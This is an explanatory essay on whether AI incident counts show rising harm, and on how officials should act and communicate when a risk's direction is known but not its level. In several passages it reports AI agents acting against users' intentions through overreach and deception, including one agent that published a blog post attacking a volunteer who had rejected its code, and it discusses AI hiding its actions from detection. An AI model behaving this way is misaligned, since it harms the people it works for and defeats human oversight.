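Capability tests show what AI systems can do, but not how often they cause harm in use. Several organizations collect reports of such harm, and their totals have been rising for years. These totals, which people often cite as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous, also rise when more people use AI, when users notice more of its failures, or when journalists and editors record more of them.

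### What the main collections count

The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020 and covers "harms or near harms" from AI systems in real use. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide what to include. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the database recorded under 100 incidents a year until 2022, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55% in the last year. Stanford HAI adds that checking by hand improves the records but delays their publication, and that the records favor prominent events and English-language media.

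The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, automates the work. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor takes clusters of related articles from a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models then classify each cluster as an *incident*, in which AI led to harm, a *hazard*, in which it plausibly could, or neither. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor's monthly count of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. At that average, the monitor would count about 3,900 incidents a year, eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database recorded in 2025.

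The two collections contain very different numbers of incidents, but both show an increase. This agreement is weaker evidence of a real increase than it seems, because both collections rely heavily on news coverage.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* includes warnings among its hazards. In September 2026 it listed a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive that AI could take over the internet within a year, and a UN official's call for regulation. It also had two entries for the same day about AI companies' leaders wanting to slow development. The number of recorded hazards will therefore rise in a month when people worry more about AI, even if AI does nothing new. According to the methodology page, articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry, so a long-running story can count more than once.

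The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause, type and severity. Based on these classifications, the MIT AI Risk Repository reports that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents every year from 2021 to 2025. Severity is harder to classify. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of ten incidents in which two expert reviewers agreed only modestly about severity, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

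### Reports that the law requires

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act also has a reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring and medicine, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules. The Act's reporting deadlines range from 2 to 15 days. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, consider these too long for an emergency, when officials may need information within hours.

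California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow and includes, for example, a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. The state will publish anonymized summaries from 2027. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline.

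These laws should reveal incidents that no journalist has heard of. But the first few years of reports will be a poor guide to the trend, because companies will still be learning what they have to report. The reporting thresholds are also so high that there may be very few reports each year.

### The factors behind a count

A count of reported incidents is the product of four factors:

reports = exposure × harm per use × share detected × share reported and included

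*Exposure* is the amount of activity in which harm could occur, such as the number of times people use an AI system. Suppose people use a system a million times in a year and one use in 1,000 causes harm, for a total of 1,000 harmful events. If people notice half of them and a tenth of those reach a database, the database gains 50 entries.

The next year, people use the system three million times and the database gains 100 entries. If people still notice half of the harmful events and a tenth of those still reach the database, there were 2,000 harmful events, or one in every 1,500 uses. Harm per use has fallen by a third while total harm has doubled. Someone deciding whether to use the system cares mostly about harm per use, and a national regulator may care more about total harm. Anyone who claims that "AI risk is rising" needs to specify which they mean.

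The same arithmetic shows that we can learn little from the 55% rise in the AI Incident Database alone. The "share recorded" in the table combines the last two factors.

| Use of AI | Share recorded | Total harm | Harm per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | unchanged | up 55% | up 55% |
| doubles | unchanged | up 55% | down 22% |
| doubles | rises by half | up 4% | down 48% |
| doubles | doubles | down 22% | down 61% |
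| doubles | halves | up 211% | up 55% |

The estimate of total harm depends on the number of reports and the share of incidents recorded, not on exposure. Total harm rose unless that share grew by more than 55%. An analyst also needs exposure data to tell whether each use became more dangerous.

Data on how much people use AI are scarce. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, cites the AI Index's findings that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years and that 88% of surveyed firms use AI. These percentages are poor denominators for an incident rate because they cannot exceed 100%, while the amount each person or firm uses AI can keep growing. An AI agent that edits files for eight hours also has many more chances to do damage than a chatbot that answers one question.

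The share of harm that people detect can rise or fall. Users may get better at spotting fake videos, but AI systems may also get better at hiding what they do. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. If so, incident counts will understate the growth in harm, because people can't report deceptions they don't notice.

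Editors also affect the total. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, reviews its new entries each quarter. There were 101 in August to October 2025, 108 in the next three months, 109 in February to April 2026 and 148 in May to July, a 36% increase over the previous quarter. But Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led him to search the country's older coverage. Fifteen of the 148 entries concern Kosovo politics or media, and without them the increase is 22%. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

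New entries are often about old events. Of the first 122 on that quarter's list, only 41 have dates in May, June or July 2026, and one is from 2020. The database therefore keeps adding incidents to past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns. A recent year will look too low next to an older one until its late entries arrive. It is fairest to compare totals taken after the same delay, for example three months after each year's end. The 55% rise probably comes close to such a comparison, since the 2026 AI Index compares its 2025 figure with the 2024 figure that, according to the consultancy RockCyber, the Index published a year earlier.

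### When the numbers are small

The most serious incidents matter most, but there are few of them. Suppose a database records four deaths linked to AI in one year and eight in the next. Chance could easily produce that doubling.

Given twelve deaths in total and no change in the underlying rate, each death is equally likely to have happened in either year. The chance of a rise at least this large, with eight or more deaths in the second year, is then 794 out of 4,096, or 19%. The split would have to be 2 and 10 for the chance to fall below 5%. If deaths had instead gone from 40 to 80, the chance would be about one in 5,000.

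The test can allow for growth in use. If people used AI three times as much in the second year and harm per use stayed the same, each death would have a 75% chance of falling in that year, and we would expect nine of the twelve there. Eight or fewer would fall there 35% of the time. So the rise from 4 to 8 is consistent both with stable total harm and with total harm that tripled in line with use.

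A result that chance could explain doesn't show that nothing changed, because a real doubling could produce such a result. The test also assumes that the deaths are unrelated. If one faulty update caused five of the eight, there is even less evidence of a general trend.

### What aviation, medicine and crime statistics teach

Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The US aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. NASA warns users of the data that reporting is voluntary and that the number of reports about a problem does not show how common it is. If the database contains a hundred separate events, at least a hundred happened, but the total could be 200 or 20,000. The reports also don't show whether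 the total has risen since last year, because fewer pilots may have reported then. NASA uses the reports mainly to find hazards that nobody had noticed.

Drug regulators have seen publicity multiply reports of side effects. In 2007 New Zealand began receiving a new version of a common thyroid tablet, with the same active ingredient but different inactive ones. The national center for side effects had received 14 reports about the drug in the previous 30 years. It received more than 1,400 over the next 18 months, as newspapers and television covered patients' complaints. Some patients may have reacted to the change, but the hundredfold rise in reports can't measure how many did.

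Specialists in drug safety partly get around the lack of exposure data by comparing shares of reports. If 5% of the reports about one drug mention liver damage, compared with 1% for other drugs, they investigate. It doesn't matter how many people take the drug, because that affects all of its reports equally. The MIT tracker's finding about fraud is the same kind of comparison and has the same weaknesses. Publicity about one kind of harm raises that harm's share, and a share can also grow simply because reports of other harms have fallen.

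The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a proportion of all AI news. Reported incidents have therefore grown more slowly than AI coverage, but coverage doesn't measure how much people use AI. A wave of articles about AI companies' stock prices would lower the proportion without making anyone safer.

Criminologists' best solution is to ask a random sample of people whether they have been victims of crime. These surveys find unreported crimes and measure the share that victims report. In the United States, the police usually learn of fewer than half of violent crimes. If that share rose from 40% to 50% and the amount of violence stayed the same, police figures would rise by a quarter.

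England and Wales had a change of this kind. In 2014 inspectors found that the police were failing to record about a fifth of the crimes reported to them, and about a third of violent ones. Forces improved their recording, and over the next five years police-recorded violence more than doubled, while the national victim survey showed no such rise. Anyone who relied on the police figures would have been wrong about the direction as well as the level. No one yet runs a comparable regular survey of harm from AI.

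### Counting agents that act against instructions

Reports are growing fastest for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing code or managing email on a user's behalf. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. METR adds cases as it finds them, so the catalogue is better for learning what agents do than for measuring a trend.

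Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, tried to measure a rise in reported AI incidents. They searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI and misbehavior or alarm and included a screenshot or a link to a conversation. A language model narrowed 3.4 million posts to 183,420 that might describe such behavior. A stronger model scored the strength of the evidence in each from 0 to 9. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored 5 or more and merged duplicates, which left 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. In one, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code.

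The number of reported incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. To allow for growing attention, the researchers measured how much discussion of the subject had grown. Posts that passed the first filter increased 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction increased 1.3-fold. Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves a nearly threefold increase that growth in discussion does not explain.

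Growth in use could still explain the rise. Several popular agents and more capable models came out during those months, and if people used agents three times as much, the rate of incidents per use would not have risen. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much agents were used, and that the increase could come from wider use, changes in reporting or a greater tendency to misbehave. Their statistical test indicates that the increase was very unlikely to be due to chance, but it can't distinguish between these causes.

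In the study, a single model scored every post, which limits drift in the measure. Changing models could have greatly affected the count, because 516 of the 698 incidents had the lowest qualifying score and a slightly stricter model might have rejected most of them. Only 30 incidents scored 7 or more. If 10 of those had fallen in the first half of the period and 20 in the second, chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about 5% of the time.

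The think tank now runs a regular count, the Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK's AI Security Institute. In August, The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reported that cases had reached a "record pace" in July. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 158 cases in June, 306 in July and 1,664 for the year.

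The doubling looks less dramatic next to the earlier figures. If the total runs to the end of July, the other five months averaged 240 incidents, so June was unusually quiet and July was about a quarter above that average. July's rate of about ten incidents a day matched the rate in the last month of the original study. If the two counts are comparable, reports rose steeply over the winter and then showed no clear trend until July. Comparing against one unusual month can mislead, as it can with forecasts of war deaths.

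These counts also feed into the OECD's incident monitor, which logged news of the original study as an incident in *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) and news of the July figures as another in *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). An analyst who treated the two collections as independent would count some of the same evidence twice.

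Public posts also cover only a small part of what companies know. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which their models behaved unexpectedly. If the companies published details of 2,000 of them in one month, the public record would grow by more than six times the observatory's July total, even if AI behaved no differently.

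### Making a trend readable

An incident collection needs to define incidents the same way from year to year. A concrete definition, such as "an agent deleted files that the user had told it to keep", will drift less than "an agent schemed", and editors can check for drift by reclassifying some old reports.

The sources also have to stay the same. A database that adds newspapers in new languages will record more incidents, so it should publish a second series from the original newspapers. It could label entries from special searches, such as the one on Kosovo, so that readers can leave them out. Even if the database keeps the same sources, a source itself can change, as X will if more software developers start posting there.

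Companies could supply the missing exposure data by publishing how many sessions or hours their agents work each month. They could also review a random sample of sessions against fixed criteria, which would measure harm per use without depending on anyone to report it. The sample would have to be large. If one session in 1,000 goes against the user's instructions, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten, and a doubling to twenty would be only borderline evidence of a change. With 100,000 sessions, a rise from 100 to 200 would leave little doubt. Reviewers would still miss behavior that an agent hid well, and outsiders would need some way to check the companies' work.

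Analysts should also divide counts into severity bands. The May to July list in Atherton's roundup includes a fake photo of a missing puppy that scammers used to ask for money and a deadly strike on a school that reportedly involved an AI targeting system, and each adds one to the total. Since experts often disagree on general severity ratings, the bands should be based on facts such as deaths or money lost. The top band is probably the least sensitive to publicity, because deaths usually attract attention anyway, but it will also have the fewest cases. Analysts therefore need to look at several bands together and report how likely each rise would be if the rate of incidents were constant.

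Rules and methods will still have to change sometimes. The OECD replaced its older software with language models in November 2024 and has been reclassifying earlier entries to match. MIT plans to reclassify the whole AI Incident Database with a better model. Reprocessing old reports keeps the categories consistent, but it can't recover events that nobody collected at the time.

If reprocessing is impossible, an organization can run the old and new methods side by side for a while. If the old method finds 300 incidents a month over six months and the new one finds 450, dividing later totals by 1.5 makes them roughly comparable with the earlier ones. This correction will fail if the new method is better at finding one kind of incident and that kind later becomes more common, so the organization should calculate it separately for each kind. Voluntary collections should also continue after compulsory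 reporting begins, because otherwise nobody will be able to tell whether a rise in 2027 came from AI or from the law.

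## Acting when the direction is known and the level is not

An official could be certain that a danger had doubled and still not know what to do about it, because whether a precaution is worth its cost depends on how large the danger is now. The danger may still be far too small to justify the expense, or it may have been large enough even before it doubled.

### The threshold for acting

The standard rule is to take a precaution if:

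probability of the disaster × loss avoided > cost of the precaution

Dividing the cost of a precaution by the loss it would prevent gives a *threshold probability*, above which the precaution is worth its cost. If a $1 million precaution would prevent a $1 billion loss, the threshold is 0.1%. A doubling of the risk could leave it below the threshold, move it across, or raise a risk that was already above it, and only the second would change the decision.

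| Risk before | Risk after | Expected loss avoided before | Expected loss avoided after | Worth $1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.002% | $10,000 | $20,000 | never |
| 0.08% | 0.16% | $800,000 | $1.6 million | only after the rise |
| 1% | 2% | $10 million | $20 million | before and after |

Suppose the official knows only that the risk was between 0.001% and 10% before it doubled, and considers every level in that range equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The range covers four tenfold steps, so each step has a 25% chance of containing the true level. A doubling crosses the 0.1% threshold only if the risk started between 0.05% and 0.1%, and the chance of that is log₁₀(2) / 4, or about 7.5%. Even a tenfold rise crosses it in only 25% of cases. So a rise in the risk usually would not change what a fully informed person should do.

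The official is not fully informed, so under the rule she should use the average of the probabilities she thinks possible. The average for this range is about 1.1%, eleven times the threshold, so she should have spent the million before the risk rose. But nine-tenths of that average comes from the possibility of a risk between 1% and 10%. If she had good reason to rule out anything above 0.1%, the average would be about 0.02% and would stay well below the threshold even if it doubled. Her decision depends mostly on how high the risk could plausibly be, and knowing the direction of the risk doesn't help her determine that.

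### What a known direction is good for

Knowing the direction of a risk is more useful for deciding how much to spend than whether to spend anything. If a city's flood defenses were about right for last year's risk, a rise in that risk is a reason to strengthen them, even if nobody can state the risk precisely. But a city that built twice the defenses it needed may still have enough after the risk has grown.

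Judgments of direction can also help an agency set priorities. If it tracks fifty risks and has time to review five this year, it can sensibly start with those that seem to have grown, because its old decisions about them are the most likely to be out of date. It should not assume that these are the largest risks.

A cheap step can be worth taking even when the risk is low. A $10,000 step that would prevent a tenth of the billion-dollar loss is worth taking at any risk above 0.01%. In the wide range above, the chance that the risk exceeded 0.01% was already 75%, and after a doubling it is 82%. It also helps if the official can reverse the step. She can cancel extra patrols if the danger recedes, but she cannot recover the money spent on a sea wall. AI companies take a step of this kind when they retest a model after a set amount of progress.

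Knowing that a risk has risen can also help the official decide whether to pay for a better estimate of its level. Suppose the risk was between 0.001% and 0.08%, with values again equally likely on a logarithmic scale. Even the highest risk in that range would not have justified spending $1 million on the precaution, so a better estimate was worth nothing to her. After the risk doubles, the range is 0.002% to 0.16%, and there is an 11% chance that the risk is above the threshold. If it is, the precaution would avoid an average of about $1.28 million in expected losses, a net gain of $280,000. She should therefore be willing to pay up to about $30,000 (11% of $280,000) to find out exactly how large the risk is.

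### How people hear a revised estimate

Officials usually have to tell others when a risk changes, and people read more into a revision than it contains. In one experiment, 62 students at the University of Oslo learned that a climate scientist now expected the sea to rise 40 cm by 2100. Some read that her previous figure was 20 cm, others that it was 60 cm. Asked what she would conclude in ten years' time, the first group answered 50 cm on average and the second 37 cm.

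Four more experiments, with Norwegian students and American internet users, gave similar results for temperatures, harvests, landslides and earthquakes. Most people expected a forecast that had changed once to change again in the same direction. Only 2% to 22%, depending on the group, took the latest figure as the best guess of the next one. The latest figure is the best guess if the forecaster is competent, because good estimates don't move in a predictable direction.

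Participants projected the trend almost as often when they believed a computer model had produced the forecasts (68%) as when they believed a human scientist had (73%). This suggests they were not mainly assuming that human experts revise too timidly, as some do, which would make another rise likely after the first. The researchers suspect that people confuse a change in the forecast with a change in the world, such as a rise in the sea, which may well continue. But participants knew almost nothing about why the fictional forecasts had changed, so the trend was one of the few clues they had.

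A trend can also hide a difference in level. In the earthquake experiment, one city's risk had risen from 20% to 35% and another's had fallen from 60% to 45%. People who saw both cities were less worried about the first, which had the lower risk. People who saw only one were about equally worried whichever city they saw. Comparing the risks made their levels meaningful, much as side-by-side comparison did for lengths and tones.

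The psychologists Sam Maglio and Evan Polman found a related effect on how near a danger feels. In one of their ten studies, described in Nathan Collins's *How Changing Predictions Affect Our Decision-Making*, 76 passers-by on a campus read that barn swallows had a 30% chance of dying out by 2050. Those told that the figure had risen from 20% felt that extinction was 11% closer than those told it had not changed, and 36% closer than those told it had fallen from 40%. By these figures, the fall changed how near extinction felt more than the rise did.

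The effect also changed what people did. At a farmers' market, the researchers offered people a free bottle of wine, either a cheaper one that was sure to be unspoiled or a better one with a 15% chance of being spoiled. Medical Xpress' *New research uncovers why an increase in probability feels riskier* (2016) reports that people were more willing to risk the better bottle if the chance of spoilage had fallen from 20% than if it had risen from 10%. The chance was 15% in both cases, so under the decision rule the choice should have been the same.

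A warning that a tiny risk has doubled can cause needless alarm, and news that a large risk has fallen can make people careless. In *How to Convey Changing Risks* (2021), an article for the US National Institutes of Health, Scott Walters and Dana Litt give an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. When US guidance changed so that vaccinated people no longer needed masks, some people took this to mean that nobody did. In a survey a week later, unvaccinated Americans were far more likely than vaccinated ones to say that they felt comfortable without a mask. Some unvaccinated people had probably felt that way before, so the survey does not show how much the announcement contributed.

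### A terrorism alert stuck on yellow

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States introduced a five-color scale, from green to red, to tell the public how the threat of terrorism was changing. The government never used the two lowest levels, green and blue. Yellow, which meant "elevated", became the normal level, and people got used to it.

"Elevated" describes direction, since a threat has to be elevated compared with something. After several years at yellow, the public had no lower setting to compare it with, so the color gave them no new information. Officials also had little reason to lower the alert. They would take the blame if they lowered it and an attack followed, but they risked almost nothing by leaving it at yellow.

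Walters and Litt contrast the terrorism alert with the five-color signs that warn of forest fires in the United States. The fire ratings depend on measurements such as humidity and how fast a fire would spread, and they go up and down with the weather. Each rating comes with instructions, such as to avoid campfires. The terrorism scale had none of these advantages. The public didn't know how officials chose the color or what to do in response.

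In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced the color-coded scale with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which was meant to issue alerts about specific, credible threats. Each alert expires on a set date unless officials justify renewing it. The threshold was so high that the department issued no alerts in the first four years, and in December 2015 it added a "bulletin" to describe general trends in terrorism. Neither the scale, which officials never lowered, nor the alert system gave the public a regular account of whether the threat was growing.

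### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock is the best-known signal of global danger. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit founded in 1945 by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, has published it since 1947. Midnight stands for global catastrophe. On 27 January 2026 the Bulletin's board moved the hands from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight. In *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board blamed increasingly aggressive major powers and pointed to the expiry of the last major US–Russian nuclear arms treaty, climate change, biological threats and AI.

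The Bulletin mostly describes the Doomsday Clock's setting as a judgment of direction, though it looks like a measurement of level. In an interview for The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*, Rachel Bronson, who then led the Bulletin, said the board judges whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years. Benedict (2017), in *The Doomsday Clockwork*, calls the Clock "not a forecasting tool" and compares the board to a doctor who considers test results alongside things that are harder to quantify. The artist who drew the Clock for a magazine cover chose its first setting, seven minutes to midnight, because it looked good to her. The board can still make sensible adjustments to that arbitrary figure, like the students who priced a keyboard after thinking about their social security numbers.

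The Bulletin encourages people to read the Clock as a level of risk. Its 2026 statement calls the setting "the closest it has ever been to catastrophe", and in 2020 its board declared the international situation more dangerous than at the height of the Cold War. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Closer than ever* (2025) asks readers to take even a one-second move as a sign of extreme danger. A move that small cannot convey extreme danger by its size, so the message depends on the Clock already being close to midnight.

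Comparing Clock settings from different decades can badly mislead. The hands stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Benedict explains that the Bulletin knew too little at the time to move them. According to UnHerd's *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off* (2020), President Kennedy later put the odds of all-out war at the peak of the crisis at between one in three and even. Kennedy may have exaggerated, but someone who read the Clock as a measure of the level of risk would conclude that the world was then about five times further from catastrophe than it is now. In 1963, after the two sides had set up a hotline and signed a partial nuclear test ban, the Bulletin reasonably judged that the risk had fallen and moved the hands back to twelve minutes.

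The National Interest's *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock* argues that nuclear danger cannot be greater now than in the 1960s and 1970s, when the Clock stood between seven and twelve minutes to midnight. Part of the answer is that the Clock now covers more than nuclear war, since the board began to consider climate change in 2007 and has since added other threats. But that change in scope means nobody can tell from the settings alone whether the world became more dangerous or the board began counting more dangers.

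Errors also accumulate over a long chain of yearly comparisons. If the board's judgment of each year's change contains an independent error of the same typical size, the typical error in the total change between 1953 and 2026 is about 8.5 times as large (the square root of 73). The Clock is therefore a better guide to whether the board thinks the danger grew last year than to whether it is greater than in 1953. No official could put "85 seconds" into the decision rule. The published reasons for each move are more useful, because readers can at least check whether a treaty has lapsed or an arsenal has grown.

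### The cost of false alarms

Following the decision rule produces false alarms. If the threshold is 0.1%, an official who acts whenever the risk is just above it will see no disaster about 999 times out of 1,000, and she will have been right to act each time. People who receive the warnings may disagree, as the Dutch and French did in 1940 after Germany had repeatedly postponed its attack.

In a 2015 laboratory experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, cited by Mu, Kaplan and Dankers in *Decision Making With Risk-Based Weather Warnings*, people trusted a warning system more and made significantly better decisions when it gave fewer false alarms. But participants in such experiments experience false alarms close together and risk much less than their homes. Residents who hear a few storm warnings a year may forget the false ones or be glad that the storm missed them.

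Even a modest loss of trust can change when an agency should issue a warning. Suppose preparing for a storm costs a household $100 and being caught unprepared costs it $1,000, so it should prepare when the chance of a storm is above 10%. The agency makes 100 forecasts, 25 each at a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of a storm. All are above 10%, so it warns every time, and half of its warnings are false alarms. If it didn't warn when the chance was 20%, it would issue 75 warnings, 40% of them false, and would miss five storms.

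If a household heeds every warning, the first policy saves it $40,000 over the 100 forecasts and the second saves it $37,500. If households heed only 80% of warnings under the first policy, that policy saves them an average of $32,000 each. The second policy then does better if having fewer false alarms persuades households to heed at least 86% of warnings, which would save them an average of $32,250. So an agency may do better not to warn about some storms that are worth preparing for, but only if it has evidence that fewer false alarms would increase people's trust this much.

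Giving people more information with each warning may preserve trust without withholding warnings. Mu and colleagues asked 341 students at the University of Exeter to decide, over 60 rounds, whether to pay to move goods into a warehouse before a possible storm. One group saw only the color of the warning. A second also saw the table that officials use to combine a storm's likelihood and impact into a color, and a third saw exactly where in the table the storm fell. More information usually helped and increased trust in the warnings, but it did not always lead to better decisions. Mu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people more often made the economically rational choice when they knew the probability.

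Warnings that a rare risk has risen are especially likely to look like false alarms. If a yearly risk doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% and stays there, an agency could repeat its warning every year for ten years and still have a 98% chance that nothing happens. The public may conclude that the agency was wrong, although its warnings were accurate. The agency can reduce this problem by giving the level along with the direction, for example "about 1 in 500 a year, up from 1 in 1,000", and by stating in advance what level would lead it to ask people to do something disruptive, such as leave their homes.
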